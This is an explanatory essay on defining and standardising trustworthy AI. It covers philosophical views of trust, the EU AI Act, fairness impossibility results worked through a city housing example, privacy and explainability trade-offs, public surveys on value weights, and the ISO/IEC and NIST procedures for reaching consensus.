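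In a passage that Ryan quotes, O'Neill also expects competent people with the same evidence to converge in their judgements of reliability, but not in their decisions to trust. This seems to favour the term "reliable AI", provided that the task is specified first. The two assessors of the housing system had the same evidence but disagreed about its reliability until the city spelled out what the system had to do. O'Neill contrasts reliability with trust, which is an attitude, so her claim leaves open whether competent people could converge on trustworthiness.

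The four positions would lead a standards body to measure different things.

| Position | What a standard would measure | In the housing case |
|---|---|---|
| Ryan: AI can only be reliable | The system's performance and, separately, the conduct of the organisations | The share of endangered households found; whether the vendor takes responsibility for errors |
| Simion and Kelp: AI can meet obligations | How dependably the system does what its kind is for | Whether it finds households in danger and gives reasons that families can use |
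| Trust belongs to the people behind AI | Management, records and liability | Who approved the system, who hears appeals and who pays for mistakes |
| O'Neill: who, and in what respect | One named party and one task at a time | Separate verdicts on the software, the vendor and the department |

EN 18286, the European standard on quality management, focuses on the vendor. That makes most sense if trust applies to people rather than to AI systems, but it would also be reasonable if another standard covered the software.

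O'Neill's approach is the most useful of the four for someone drafting a standard because it requires neither a theory of machine minds nor a history of the product. But it produces a set of verdicts, which a buyer who wants a single answer still has to combine.

### The AI Act's assumption

The EU's AI Act appears to side with those who hold that people can place trust in AI systems themselves. Ferrario (2026), in *High-Risk AI Systems and the Problem of Identity*, describes the expert group's guidelines as the backbone of the Act's approach to trustworthiness and writes that they rest on this "non-trivial assumption".

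Ferrario shares the assumption and builds on Katherine Hawley's view that trusting someone means believing they have a commitment and relying on them to meet it. An AI system's commitments would be written in its documentation, for example as a promised level of accuracy. Simion and Kelp had already objected that Hawley's view lets someone be trustworthy by avoiding commitments. They imagine a self-driving car that will not commit to taking its passenger anywhere. Under Ferrario's scheme, a vendor could similarly promise very little and always deliver it, so someone else would need to check that the promises are worth having.

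Ferrario mainly asks when an updated system is still the same system. This matters under the Act because a "substantial modification" to a high-risk system requires a new conformity assessment. A modification is substantial if the provider did not plan for it in the original assessment and it either affects compliance with the Act's requirements or changes the system's intended purpose. In one of Ferrario's examples, a hospital uses AI to sort emergency patients by priority. During a respiratory disease outbreak, the provider retrains the system overnight for about a month and adds new fairness constraints. The provider insists it is the same system, while many clinicians think it needs a full reassessment.

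To settle such cases, Ferrario would compare the system's purpose, "trustworthiness profile" and "trustworthiness level" before and after the change. The profile sets out the requirements the system must meet, such as accuracy and fairness. The level is a single score that combines the results. Scores fall into a few bands, so a dip within a band would not matter, but a drop into a lower one should prompt regulators to consider a new assessment.

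A score like this would give two assessors the same answer if they used the same formula. Ferrario does not assume one correct set of weights, and asks providers to declare and justify their own. Whether an update counts as an improvement can depend on those weights. Suppose the housing vendor retrains its software. The old version identified 90 of the 150 households in danger (60%), with a gap of 30 percentage points between disabled applicants and the rest. The new one identifies 84 (56%), and the gap shrinks to 3 points. Let the score be a weighted average of the percentage identified and 100 minus the gap. With equal weights, the score rises from 65 to 76.5. If the percentage identified has nine-tenths of the weight, the score falls from 61 to 60.1.

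The Act probably does not need the assumption about trust to work. Its duties fall on providers and others responsible for AI systems, and a court can punish these people and organisations. Ferrario and Hatherley (2026), in *Update Opacity*, describe correct functioning under the Act as "a regulatory proxy for trustworthiness". A regulator can check whether a system functions correctly without deciding whether software could ever betray anyone, so Ryan could accept almost every test in the Act and object only to the word "trustworthy".

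### Whether the argument can end

Some disagreements about words continue for generations among people who know the subject well. In *Essentially Contested Concepts*, Gallie (1955) proposed an explanation for an important group of these disagreements, including those about "art" and "democracy". People use these terms to praise something complicated and have good reasons to emphasise different parts of it. Bowker (2026) explains in *When I say essentially contested concept* that Gallie thought disagreement is a defining feature of such concepts and that sharper definitions or better data will not remove it.

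Gallie's test has seven conditions, and trustworthy AI clearly meets the first four in the table.

| Condition | Does trustworthy AI meet it? |
|---|---|
| The term expresses approval | Yes. Vendors advertise with it |
| What it praises has several parts | Yes. NIST lists seven characteristics |
| Reasonable people can weight the parts differently | Yes. The AI RMF has no formula for combining them |
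| The meaning is open to revision as circumstances change | Yes. The OECD updated its principles in 2024 |
| The rivals know that others use the term differently | In part |
| The rivals all claim to follow the same original example | Doubtful |
| Continued argument improves everyone's use of the term | Possibly |

The fifth condition separates a real dispute from a misunderstanding. Metzinger, like Simion and Kelp, knows that others disagree with him. The researchers who use "bias" to mean different things are not disputing anything with each other.

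The sixth condition, a shared example, causes the most difficulty. Rival ideas of democracy might all look back to the same revolutions, but there is no AI system that everyone admires as a model of trustworthiness. A trustworthy person is the natural alternative, but Metzinger and Ryan deny that software can follow that example. The EU guidelines did much to popularise the phrase, as Freiman notes, but ISO/IEC took their characteristics from their own earlier documents. Evnine (2014), in *Essentially Contested Concepts and Semantic Externalism*, treats the shared example as the key to Gallie's theory, and on that reading trustworthy AI probably fails to meet the condition. Evnine adds that other interpreters play the condition down, and on their looser reading trustworthy AI probably meets it.

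If trustworthy AI is essentially contested, then people who reject a published definition may be neither confused nor acting in bad faith. A committee that waited for the argument to end would never publish a definition, but it could publish one for a particular purpose, such as buying housing software, and expect to revise it. Some definitions would still be better than others, because people can argue well or badly about a contested concept.

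Opponents of the view that "trustworthy AI" is an essentially contested term would say that it is merely vague, and that drafters can fix this by stipulating what it means for a given purpose. Legislators set a voting age even though there is no exact moment when a child becomes an adult, and inspectors certify cars as roadworthy without first settling what roadworthiness really is. Opponents might add that calling the term "essentially contested" is a convenient excuse for a committee that doesn't want to commit to a definition.

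The opponent is right about many of the disagreements between the published texts. A committee can specify which sense of "reliable" it means, or whether "explainability" refers to how a system works or what its output means, and hardly anyone's values are at stake. It can also set a pass mark, as the city did, but a family that the system missed could still think the mark is wrong. Similarly, people campaign to change the voting age even though election officials all apply the same number.

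## Why the listed characteristics cannot all be maximised together

Even if a committee agreed on what each characteristic means and how to test for it, it could still be unable to reach a verdict on a real system, because a change that helps the system pass one test can make it fail another. NIST's *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023), the chapter of the AI RMF that sets out the seven characteristics, warns that "tradeoffs are usually involved". Some of these conflicts may ease as software improves, but others follow from arithmetic, and the best known of those arises within a single characteristic, fairness.

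### Two tests of fairness

COMPAS, a tool made by Northpointe, scores American defendants on how likely they are to reoffend. The news organisation ProPublica called it biased because, among defendants who did not reoffend, it had rated black defendants as high-risk nearly twice as often as white ones. Northpointe answered that about the same proportion of defendants rated high-risk in each group went on to reoffend, so the rating meant the same thing for both. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, showed that both sides could be right. Because the two groups reoffended at different rates, a tool with the property Northpointe described had to make at least one type of error more often for one group than for the other.

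The housing system can show how this works. Suppose the city drops its limit of 200 places and gives aid to every household that the software flags as likely to lose its home. It tests the software on the records of 1,000 past applicants from the north of the city and 1,000 from the south, and calculates four figures for each district:

- p, the base rate, is the share of all households that lost their homes.
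- PPV, the positive predictive value, is the share of flagged households that lost their homes.
- FNR, the false negative rate, is the share of households that lost their homes without a flag from the software.
- FPR, the false positive rate, is the share of households that kept their homes but got a flag anyway.

Anyone who knows three of these figures can work out the fourth. In a district with N applicants, pN households lost their homes. The software flagged a share 1 − FNR of them, which makes pN(1 − FNR) correct flags. A share PPV of all flags is correct and a share 1 − PPV is wrong, so the number of wrong flags is the number of correct ones multiplied by (1 − PPV)/PPV. To get FPR, divide the wrong flags by the (1 − p)N households that kept their homes. N cancels, which leaves the equation that Chouldechova uses:

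FPR = [p/(1 − p)] × [(1 − PPV)/PPV] × (1 − FNR)

Now suppose half of the northern households lose their homes but only a fifth of the southern ones do, and that the positive predictive value is 70% and the false negative rate is 30% in both districts.

| | North | South |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Lost their homes (p) | 500 (50%) | 200 (20%) |
| Correct flags | 350 | 140 |
| Wrong flags | 150 | 60 |
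| Households in danger that the software missed | 150 | 60 |
| PPV | 350/500 = 70% | 140/200 = 70% |
| FNR | 150/500 = 30% | 60/200 = 30% |
| FPR | 150/500 = 30% | 60/800 = 7.5% |

In both districts, 70% of the software's flags are correct, and the software flags 70% of the households in danger of losing their homes. But a household that would have kept its home is four times as likely to get aid in the north as in the south. The whole difference comes from the base rate, p, because p/(1 − p) is 1 in the north and 0.25 in the south.

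The city could try to make the false positive rates equal, but either PPV or FNR would then get worse. Cutting the northern rate to 7.5% while keeping PPV at 70% would raise the northern FNR to 82.5%. The software would then find about 88 of the 500 northern households in danger, down from 350. Raising the southern rate to 30% is impossible at the same PPV, because the rate would reach only 10.7% even if the software found every household in danger. If the city gave up on equal PPV and flagged more southern households to reach 30%, only about 37% of southern flags would be correct. Caseworkers who noticed this would have a reason to take southern flags less seriously.

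The gap between the groups was smaller in the COMPAS data, where Chouldechova gives reoffending rates of 51% for black defendants and 39% for white defendants. If the positive predictive value and false negative rate were equal for both groups, that difference alone would make the false positive rate about 1.6 times as high for black defendants.

### When the conflict disappears

COMPAS and the housing system produce scores, and the choice of cut-off for "high-risk" might look like the cause of the trouble. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved that the conflict remains without a cut-off. They considered tools that give each person a probability, and set three conditions:

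- Calibration within groups: of the households that get a score of 30%, about 30% lose their homes, in each group separately.
- Balance for the positive class: households that lose their homes have the same average score in both groups.
- Balance for the negative class: households that keep their homes have the same average score in both groups.

A tool can meet all three conditions only if it predicts perfectly or the groups have the same base rate. In the example of the two districts, let x be the average score of households that lose their homes and y the average score of those that keep them. The balance conditions require x and y to be the same in both districts. Calibration requires the scores in each district to add up to the number of households that lose their homes. In the north, 500x + 500y = 500, so y = 1 − x. In the south, 200x + 800y = 200, so y = (1 − x)/4. Both equations hold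 only if x = 1 and y = 0, which means the tool is certain about every household and always right.

If the districts had the same base rate, the two equations would be identical and the three conditions would not conflict. A tool could then meet all three by giving every household the same score, although that would not help anyone decide whom to house. A tool that flags households rather than scoring them can also avoid the conflict, even if the base rates differ, by never flagging a household wrongly. FPR is then zero in both districts, even if the tool misses some households in danger.

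Settling for approximate fairness does not avoid the problem. Kleinberg and colleagues also proved that a tool can come close to meeting all three conditions only if its predictions are close to perfect or the base rates are close to equal. But the conflict shrinks as the base rates get closer. With base rates of 22% and 20% and the same PPV and FNR as before, the false positive rates would be 8.5% and 7.5%, a difference unlikely to lead to a lawsuit.

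The proof applies to any method of scoring people, so the conflict would remain even if the city gave the work back to its caseworkers. The city could, however, check whether its base rates are accurate. If its records miss families who lose their homes and move in with relatives, and this is more common in the south, part of the recorded difference between the districts comes from the missing data. Better records would then reduce the conflict, but the part caused by the real difference in need would remain.

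### Choosing a measure for the use

The impossibility results matter less if some of the fairness measures are unimportant for the task. In the housing case, a flag brings help. The low false positive rate in the south means that few households there were offered help they did not need, so those left unflagged have only a weak complaint. The city has more reason to care about FNR, since a missed household may become homeless, and FNR is the same in both districts.

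The same numbers would be much more troubling in a courtroom. Chouldechova examines a simple rule that gives longer sentences to defendants flagged by a tool. If the table described defendants and a flag added ten months, northerners who would never have reoffended would serve an extra three months on average, compared with about three weeks for southerners who would never have reoffended.

Chouldechova leaves out another common measure, statistical parity, which requires a tool to flag the same share of each group. It suits hiring or university admissions, where the law may call for equal proportions, but is hard to justify for predicting crime. It would also be odd for the city to flag as many households in the south as in the north when the north has more than twice as many in danger.

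Companies already choose different measures of fairness for different products. The National Academies' *Assessing and Improving AI Trustworthiness* (2021) includes three cases that Joaquin Quiñonero Candela of Facebook described at a NIST-sponsored workshop that year. For a video-call camera that worked less well on darker skin, fairness could mean a minimum quality for everyone. During elections in India, it could mean that risky posts had the same chance of reaching a human moderator whatever their region or language. For hate speech, it could mean considering outcomes, because attacks on some groups do more damage than attacks on others.

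This answer is good for a buyer with one use in mind, but less helpful to NIST or SC 42, which write for many uses at once. They can ask the city to pick a fairness measure and defend the choice, but any single measure they picked for housing, sentencing and cameras would be wrong for some users.

A suitable measure can also leave people out. Michael Kearns, a computer scientist at the University of Pennsylvania, told the workshop that trade-offs may be unavoidable between fairness to different subgroups, and between fairness and accuracy. A city that closed the gap between disabled applicants and everyone else might still serve disabled applicants over 65 poorly. Kearns also pointed out that group measures don't guarantee fairness to any individual. Some researchers aim for the best possible result for whichever group does worst, which is reasonable but differs from aiming for equality.

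### Privacy and small groups

Some items on the list also conflict with each other. AI systems can reveal the data they learned from. At the 2021 workshop, Ilya Mironov of Facebook described attacks that had extracted names and addresses from GPT-2, an early text generator, including details that appeared only once in its training data. The housing system learns from records of debt, illness and family breakdown, so its vendor has good reason to protect those records.

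Differential privacy adds random noise to a calculation so that the result barely depends on any one person's record. Hiding one person takes as much noise in a small group as in a large one, so the noise distorts the rates for small groups more. If it typically shifts a count by 5, a district where 500 of 1,000 households are in danger might seem to have 505, which changes the rate from 50% to 50.5%. In a group of 40 refugee families with 8 in danger, the same shift could raise the rate from 20% to 32.5%, or cut it to 7.5% and lead the city to conclude that refugees hardly need help.

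Differential privacy conflicts with accuracy, and also with fairness because the errors fall mostly on minorities. *People can change, and patterns can be broken* (Bosri, Lorimer and colleagues, 2026) describes this as an established problem and lists several others. Some techniques that make a system fairer also make it easier to work out whether a particular person's record was in the training data, and so do some defences against tampering.

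NIST links the loss of accuracy to conditions such as sparse data, and more data would often help. With 4,000 refugee families, a shift of 5 would hardly matter. But a city cannot increase the number of refugees to get more data, and collecting more details about the ones it has would work against protecting their privacy.

NIST also mentions a possible conflict between privacy and interpretability. The most useful explanation for a rejected family might be that three similar households on its street kept their homes, but this would reveal a lot about those neighbours.

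Not every pair of characteristics conflicts. Aleksander Madry of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology told the workshop that transparency can improve security, because opaque systems are hard to diagnose and open ones can attract a community that helps to secure them. Some engineers have tried to protect systems by keeping their workings secret, which he called counterproductive.

### Whether explanations cost accuracy

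People often cite explainability and accuracy as an example of a trade-off, but researchers disagree about how common it is. *Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI)* (2025), a survey of the field, presents it as a general tendency. A decision tree, which works through a series of simple questions, is easy to follow but often not very accurate on complex tasks. A large neural network can be very accurate, but its users cannot readily see how it reaches its results.

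Tests have found a smaller loss of accuracy than this suggests. *Investigating the Duality of Interpretability and Explainability in Machine Learning* (2025) describes work by Johansson and colleagues, who compared opaque and interpretable models on 16 classification tasks from drug research. The opaque models were more accurate, but by a limited margin. The review also covers a study of real policy settings that found no direct trade-off.

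Newer methods have narrowed the gap on tabular data, which is arranged in rows and columns like the city's records. *XNNTab* (2025) presents a neural network designed to be interpretable. The network beat simpler interpretable models on nearly all the datasets tested with "very little compromise on performance", although two widely used opaque methods did slightly better on one dataset.

In some designs, there is still a trade-off between interpretability and accuracy. *Interpretable Tabular Foundation Models via In-Context Kernel Regression* (2026) describes a system that predicts each new case from a weighted mix of past ones, which a person can look up. At its most accurate settings, it drew on the equivalent of 11% to 29% of the past cases. With 1,000 past applications, a caseworker would have to read between 110 and 290 files to check one decision. Users can make the system rely on fewer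 cases, but it then becomes somewhat less accurate.

Interpretability may also trade off against something other than accuracy. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026) tested 16 interpretable methods on 216 datasets and found that those designed to produce the sparsest models took significantly longer to train. A housing department would probably rather pay more for computing than miss more families.

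A vendor could instead keep an opaque model and add a second program that explains its results afterwards. *Improving Explanations* (2026) notes that this does not reduce accuracy, but that the explanation may poorly reflect what the model did. A rejected family could receive a clear and sensible reason that had little to do with its rank. Agus Sudjianto of the bank Wells Fargo argued at the 2021 workshop that critical decisions such as credit approval require models that are interpretable in themselves, and the same argument applies to housing.

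The city should therefore check whether good explanations reduce accuracy. It can ask vendors for both kinds of model and compare them on its own records. The fairness equation holds for any model, so this comparison cannot find one that avoids it.

### From scores to a verdict

When characteristics really conflict, someone has to decide how much each one counts. Suppose two vendors offer the city systems X and Y, and the assessors agree on every score out of ten. Which system ranks higher still depends on the weight given to each characteristic, as with the vendor's retrained software.

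| System | Accuracy | Explainability | Privacy | Total with weights 0.6, 0.2, 0.2 | Total with weights 0.4, 0.4, 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 9 | 4 | 6 | 7.4 | 6.4 |
| Y | 7 | 8 | 6 | 7.0 | 7.2 |

A housing manager who mainly wants to find families in danger might choose the first set of weights and buy X. A lawyer who represents rejected families might choose the second set and buy Y. X is 2 points ahead on accuracy and 4 points behind on explainability, so it has the higher total whenever accuracy has more than twice the weight of explainability. The test results don't determine whether accuracy should have that much weight.

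Even without weights, the decision would involve a value judgement. If the city required at least 5 on every characteristic, it would exclude X. If it judged each system by its lowest score, in the spirit of NIST's remark about the weakest characteristic, Y would win by 6 to 4. A weighted average lets high accuracy make up for poor explanations, while a minimum does not, and people can reasonably disagree about which rule suits public housing.

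Evidence such as these scores can often still shorten the list of candidates before anyone has to argue about values. For example, a third system with 6 for accuracy, 3 for explainability and 5 for privacy would be worse than X and Y on everything, so the manager and the lawyer could both reject it.

### How people weigh the characteristics

The city could ask the public for the weights. In an early study, *How Different Groups Prioritize Ethical Values for Responsible AI*, Jakesch, Buçinca and colleagues (2022) surveyed AI practitioners, online crowdworkers and a representative sample of Americans. Each participant picked the five most important values from a list of 12. In the representative sample, 76% picked safety, and more than 60% picked each of performance, privacy and accountability. The AI practitioners were less likely to pick safety and performance, and more likely to pick fairness,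 dignity and inclusiveness.

Jakesch and colleagues also asked what developers should do when two values conflict. Most people put privacy ahead of performance. On fairness against performance, the representative sample split almost evenly, while practitioners leaned further towards fairness. Preferences also varied by use, with participants across the three groups favouring performance for medical diagnosis and film recommendations, and fairness for bank loans and advertising.

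The practitioners may not be typical of their profession, because the researchers recruited most of them through Twitter. About half described themselves as liberal, compared with about a quarter of the representative sample, and liberals in general were more likely to choose fairness. People who had experienced discrimination were no more likely than others to put fairness ahead of performance, so adding a few of them to a committee might not increase its support for fairness.

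More recently, Bosri and colleagues gave 777 Americans choices about automated decisions in prison sentencing, hiring, mortgages and health insurance. When fairness conflicted with accuracy, most people chose accuracy in every setting, from 68% for hiring to 80% for prison sentences. The large difference from the even split in 2022 may reflect the different questions the two studies asked. Bosri and colleagues illustrated bias with a system that favoured brunettes, and their fairest option came with "highly incorrect" results. The answers might have been very different if the system had favoured white people. Some participants also rejected the choice itself, because they thought giving people incorrect results was unfair.

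Choices between fairness and privacy varied more with the scenario. The privacy risk was that an employee could work out whether someone's sensitive data had helped to train the system. In the hiring scenario, 76% of participants put fairness first, as did 63% in the prison scenario. In the mortgage scenario, 60% put privacy first, and a smaller majority did so for health insurance. The sensitive data also differed, covering criminal records in the hiring scenario, which some participants thought employers ought to see anyway, and mental health problems in the insurance scenario. A single weight for "privacy" would therefore misrepresent what many participants wanted.

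Priorities also differ between countries. *The User-first Approach to AI Ethics* (Carroll, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment with 829 people in the United States, China, Germany and Australia. Each person made 11 choices between two imaginary AI systems, each with a different set of four ethical features. Overall, privacy had the most influence on people's choices, followed by fairness and transparency. Sustainability and solidarity came last. Australian participants gave privacy more weight than the average, while Chinese participants gave it much less and put fairness and transparency first.

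The ranking makes these preferences look stronger than they were. If two systems differed only in that one had the top-ranked feature, privacy, and the other had the bottom-ranked one, solidarity, the study's statistical model implies that people would choose the one with privacy about 56% of the time. Nearly half of the participants (47%) belonged to a group that showed almost no preference between the principles, apart from a slight one for responsibility. Carroll and colleagues suggest that these people may trust institutions to take care of the rest. They may also have found the survey dull and answered without much thought.

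Even one person can be unsure how much weight to give each characteristic. *The Constitutional Coverage Trilemma in AI Governance* (2026) reports a survey in which 1,789 American adults chose between five values for AI, two at a time, and saw each pair twice with the order reversed. Among the 1,649 people in the final analysis, the two answers matched about 79% of the time. People took around nine seconds longer on pairs where they contradicted themselves, which suggests that they found the values hard to choose between and were not simply answering at random.

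If a city ran its own survey, the weights it got would thus depend on whom it asked, how it described the choice and what the system was for. Combining the answers would also be a problem, because majority votes can be inconsistent. The survey would still be useful, since officials who guessed at the public's priorities could easily be wrong. But it could not show that the public's weights were right. Even if most residents cared little about explanations, a rejected family would still have a case for getting one.

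NIST writes in the AI RMF that analyses can show that a trade-off exists and how large it is, but "do not answer questions about how to navigate the tradeoff". The answer depends on the values at stake in each setting, and NIST asks organisations to resolve trade-offs transparently and in a way they can justify.

The city could meet NIST's request by publishing its weights and the reasons for them before the vendors submit their bids. Residents could then object while there was still time to change the weights, and officials could not choose weights afterwards to suit a vendor they already preferred.

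## How a draft becomes a consensus standard

The city can decide on its weights after hearing objections, but no official can decide for the countries on an international committee. ISO and IEC therefore need rules for when a text has enough support to publish. The current rules are in the 2026 edition of their Directives, Part 1, which ISO/IEC (2026) describe as the first single set of procedures for both organisations. These rules apply to SC 42, the joint committee on AI.

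### Who votes

Each country has one vote, cast by its national body. A national body that joins a committee as a participating member, or P-member, must vote on every formal question. It can instead join as an observer, which lets it comment and attend meetings. In the two most important ballots, on the enquiry draft and the final draft, every national body may vote, even if it took no part in the committee's work.

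Companies, charities and individual experts have no vote. They can help write the text if a national body nominates them to a working group, and try to influence their country's position. ISO explains that its members circulate the enquiry draft as widely as possible in their countries and base the national vote on the comments they get. If the housing vendor and a tenants' association are in the same country, one vote has to represent both. The Directives encourage a national body to abstain when interested parties in its country cannot agree.

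### The stages

| Stage | What happens | Time for votes or comments | What it takes to move on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proposal | A national body or another authorised proposer asks for a new standard | 12 weeks, or 8 if the chair agrees | Two-thirds of the P-members voting; at least four of them (five in larger committees) must also commit experts |
| Working draft | Experts in a working group write the text | No fixed period | Consensus in the group |
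| Committee draft | National bodies comment | 8 to 16 weeks | Consensus among the P-members, as judged by the chair |
| Enquiry draft | All national bodies may vote and comment | 12 weeks | Two-thirds of P-members' votes in favour; no more than a quarter of all votes against |
| Final draft | All national bodies may vote, but the committee can no longer make technical changes | 6 weeks | The same as for the enquiry draft |
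| Publication | The central office corrects errors and publishes the standard | None | None |

A committee can skip some of these stages. The chair may leave out the committee draft if the working group already agrees, and an enquiry draft that passes without technical changes goes straight to publication.

A committee that cannot settle the technical issues in time can publish a Technical Specification instead. This needs approval from two-thirds of the P-members voting, with no limit on votes against from the wider membership. TS 5723, the vocabulary that defines trustworthiness, is a Technical Specification. The current rules allow competing Technical Specifications if they do not conflict with an international standard, so ISO and IEC could arguably publish a second definition of trustworthiness alongside the first.

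### How a chair judges consensus

Until the enquiry ballot, a text moves forward by consensus, which ISO/IEC define as general agreement without "sustained opposition to substantial issues" from any important interest. Participants must also try to take everyone's views into account and reconcile conflicting arguments, but they do not have to agree unanimously.

The committee's leadership, mainly the chair, interprets "sustained", "substantial" and "important", with some guidance from the Directives. Under that guidance, opposition is sustained if members express it at minuted meetings, an important part of the interests concerned maintains it, and it is incompatible with what the rest of the committee has agreed. But the leadership decides, case by case, which interests are concerned.

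Suppose a consumer group that follows SC 42 as a liaison insists that a standard should require reasons for every refusal of a public benefit, and only one small country supports it. One chair might decide that the group represents an important interest, because it speaks for millions of applicants, and the leadership would then have to try in good faith to resolve the objection. Another chair might see two isolated objectors, record their view and move on. "Consensus" therefore has no rigorous definition either under the test of two assessors, since two chairs could reach different decisions on the same facts.

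The consumer group could not veto the draft even under the first chair, because sustained opposition must be addressed but need not be resolved. If the chair is unsure whether there is consensus on a revised committee draft, the support of two-thirds of the P-members voting can be enough.

### How the ballots work

In the enquiry and final ballots, approval depends on a vote count rather than the chair's judgement. A draft passes if at least two-thirds of the votes cast by P-members are in favour and no more than a quarter of all votes cast are against. Abstentions do not count towards either figure.

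The two conditions can give different results. Suppose 24 P-members vote on a draft, 17 for and 7 against. The 71% in favour meets the first condition, but the 29% against is too high for the second. If nobody else votes, the draft fails, so a committee voting alone needs three-quarters in favour. If 16 other countries also vote, all in favour, the share against falls to 7 out of 40, or 17.5%, and the draft passes. Countries outside the committee can also defeat a draft. If 20 of the 24 P-members vote for it but 8 of the 16 other countries vote against, 12 of the 40 votes, or 30%, are against and it fails.

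A vote against a draft counts only if it comes with technical comments. If it is unclear whether the comments are technical, the committee's leadership contacts the national body, and the dispute can go up to ISO's and IEC's management. This rule prevents countries from blocking a standard without explaining why, but it is awkward for a subject like trustworthy AI. A country may object to a standard for AI in housing because it believes no family should lose a home on the advice of software. To make its vote count, it would have to turn that belief into a technical comment on, say, the clause about human oversight.

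### What happens to a comment

In 2021, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with risks from advanced technology, sent NIST comments on the draft *Trust and Artificial Intelligence* (Stanton and Jensen, 2021). The draft discussed why people trust AI systems. NIST described the draft's model as an equation for the factors in a user's decision to trust.

The Future of Life Institute's *AI User Trust Comments* (2021) is a form for commenting on a NIST draft, with columns for comment number, line number, comment and resolution. The institute filled in six rows. One corrects a table's title, and another corrects a reference to a different table. In a third, the institute asks how the draft's equation would work when a doctor uses AI on a patient's behalf. In its comment on line 163, it asks NIST to define the draft's nine characteristics of trustworthiness, and notes that a table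 listed in the contents, which might have held the definitions, is missing.

The most ambitious comment, at line 555, proposes adding "loyalty", meaning how far a system serves the goals and interests of a particular person or organisation. In another comment, the institute gives the example of a medical system that could be loyal to the patient, to a hospital that wants to cut costs, or to a doctor who wants to avoid liability. The resolution column, where the drafters record their decision, is blank.

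NIST's form had no column for proposed changes, although the institute had used a form with a "Suggested change" column for an earlier NIST draft on explainable AI. ISO's template has a column for proposed changes, and its last column is for the secretariat's decision on each comment. A comment is easier to act on when it proposes exact wording. Drafters can correct a table's title in seconds, but to address the institute's comment on loyalty, they have to decide whether to add a tenth characteristic or expand an existing one, such as accountability.

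The institute would first have to persuade a national body or a liaison organisation to submit the same proposal to SC 42. Suppose the American national body agrees and comments on a committee draft, proposing a new entry that defines loyalty as "the degree to which a system serves the interests of the person it acts for". Within four weeks of the comment deadline, the committee's secretariat circulates all the comments and proposes what to do next. The working group that wrote the draft usually meets to discuss them. It could accept the entry, adapt it into a note under accountability, or reject it because a housing system acts for both the city and the applicants. The committee has to respond to every comment. If the secretariat proposes to move on without a meeting, any two P-members can insist on one.

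If the group rejects the entry, the American body can raise it again at the enquiry stage and vote against the draft, but it cannot vote in favour on condition that the committee adds loyalty. After the ballot, the secretariat has 12 weeks to circulate a report that includes its observations on each comment. Comments made at the final ballot come too late to change the draft, because the committee keeps them for the next revision.

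A P-member can also appeal within eight weeks. An appeal against SC 42 goes to its parent committee, JTC 1, and can continue up to the organisations' governing boards. Appeals about drafts must involve a question of principle or a possible threat to the reputation of ISO or IEC. During an appeal, work on the draft continues up to and including the final ballot. The institute could not appeal by itself, so it would depend on its national body still caring about loyalty.

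Commenting to NIST was much simpler because the Future of Life Institute needed no sponsor and NIST accepted even anonymous comments. NIST promised to "review and adjudicate" every comment before publishing a final version, but it withdrew the draft on 4 January 2023. The Future of Life Institute raised loyalty again in its comments on the first draft of the AI RMF, and the published framework does not list loyalty among its seven characteristics of trustworthy AI.

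### What NIST means by "consensus-driven"

NIST decides its final texts itself, without a vote. It nevertheless promised a "consensus-driven, open, and collaborative process" when it asked for information about the future AI RMF in July 2021, and it still describes the process as consensus-driven on its website. There it lists workshops, requests for comments and direct contact with companies, universities and civil society groups, and says it "has considered all suggestions".

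This fits the part of the ISO/IEC definition about considering views and trying to reconcile them, but it is much weaker evidence that no important party still objected at the end. A company that strongly opposed the list of characteristics could say so in a comment, but it could not make NIST count supporters and opponents. "Consultative" would therefore have been clearer than "consensus-driven", which can mean that NIST looked for wording most participants could accept, but not that they approved the result.

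ISO/IEC also leaves it to a chair to decide whether a committee draft has consensus, so its process differs less from NIST's than it may seem. However, the countries on the committee can later reject the draft in a ballot, a check that NIST's participants don't have. The White House could order changes to the AI RMF by itself, but the United States would need other countries' votes to change an SC 42 standard.

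NIST's approach has advantages too. A small charity can send its comments directly to the drafters instead of competing with large companies for influence over a national position. The agency can keep a text coherent because it doesn't have to trade clauses for votes. It also published the AI RMF about 18 months after the request for information, while an ISO/IEC project can take twice as long.

### Zero drafts

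NIST is now trying to combine its open consultation with the formal votes of standards bodies. Its "zero drafts" project, announced in March 2025, prepares early texts with public input and offers them to standards bodies as proposals. Dunietz calls this "pre-standardization" in *AI Standards Zero Drafts*. NIST says it had repeatedly heard that AI standards were needed quickly and that they required expertise from people who don't usually take part in standards work. Speed and broader participation conflict, because a committee with more kinds of expert usually has more disagreements to resolve.

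For each topic, NIST publishes an outline, collects comments, writes a draft and revises it after further rounds of comment. It then submits the result to a standards body. Under the ISO/IEC rules, anyone proposing a standard should make every effort to supply a first working draft, and a zero draft could serve as one. NIST may not propose work to SC 42 itself, so the proposal would probably have to come through ANSI, the American national body.

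The project has two topics so far. One is documentation of AI models and datasets. *Guidance and Templates for Public-Facing AI Documentation* (Amironesei and Dunietz, 2026) is the first full draft, produced in July 2026. ANSI's *NIST Seeks Public Comments on Initial “Zero Draft” for AI Documentation* (2026) gave 16 September as the deadline for comments, and NIST said the next revision might be the last before submission. The other is testing and evaluation, for which NIST published a detailed outline in 2025. The project page still listed only an outline as of its 30 July 2026 update.

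Neither draft would settle what makes an AI system trustworthy. The documentation draft lists information that developers should or could publish, which might help the city compare vendors. The testing draft would give organisations a framework but let them define their own requirements, so the city would still have to choose its 70% threshold. Their limited scope probably makes the drafts easier for a committee to accept.

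Zero drafts could save time at the start, when a working group might otherwise have no text to work from, but they would not shorten the ballots that follow. NIST warns that the drafts "ultimately will be NIST proposals" and that standards bodies will probably change them. Someone who persuades NIST to include a clause may have to defend it again before a committee where other countries vote.

### Where the procedure goes wrong

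At the standard lengths, a text that goes through every stage spends 38 weeks out for votes or comments: 12 for the proposal, 8 for the committee draft, 12 for the enquiry draft and 6 for the final draft. The Directives allow up to 50 more weeks for preparing the enquiry and final drafts, circulating the final draft and publishing the standard. The total is up to 88 weeks, not counting the time spent writing the working draft or arguing about the committee draft, and the housing vendor could retrain its software several times before the standard appeared.

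ISO and IEC try to limit delays by cancelling projects that have not reached the final ballot within 36 months, with one possible extension of up to a year. The deadline discourages prolonged argument, but it also helps anyone who would prefer no standard at all. The European Commission has proposed ways to speed up European standards, but any procedure that shortens comment periods gives volunteers and small organisations less time to read the drafts.

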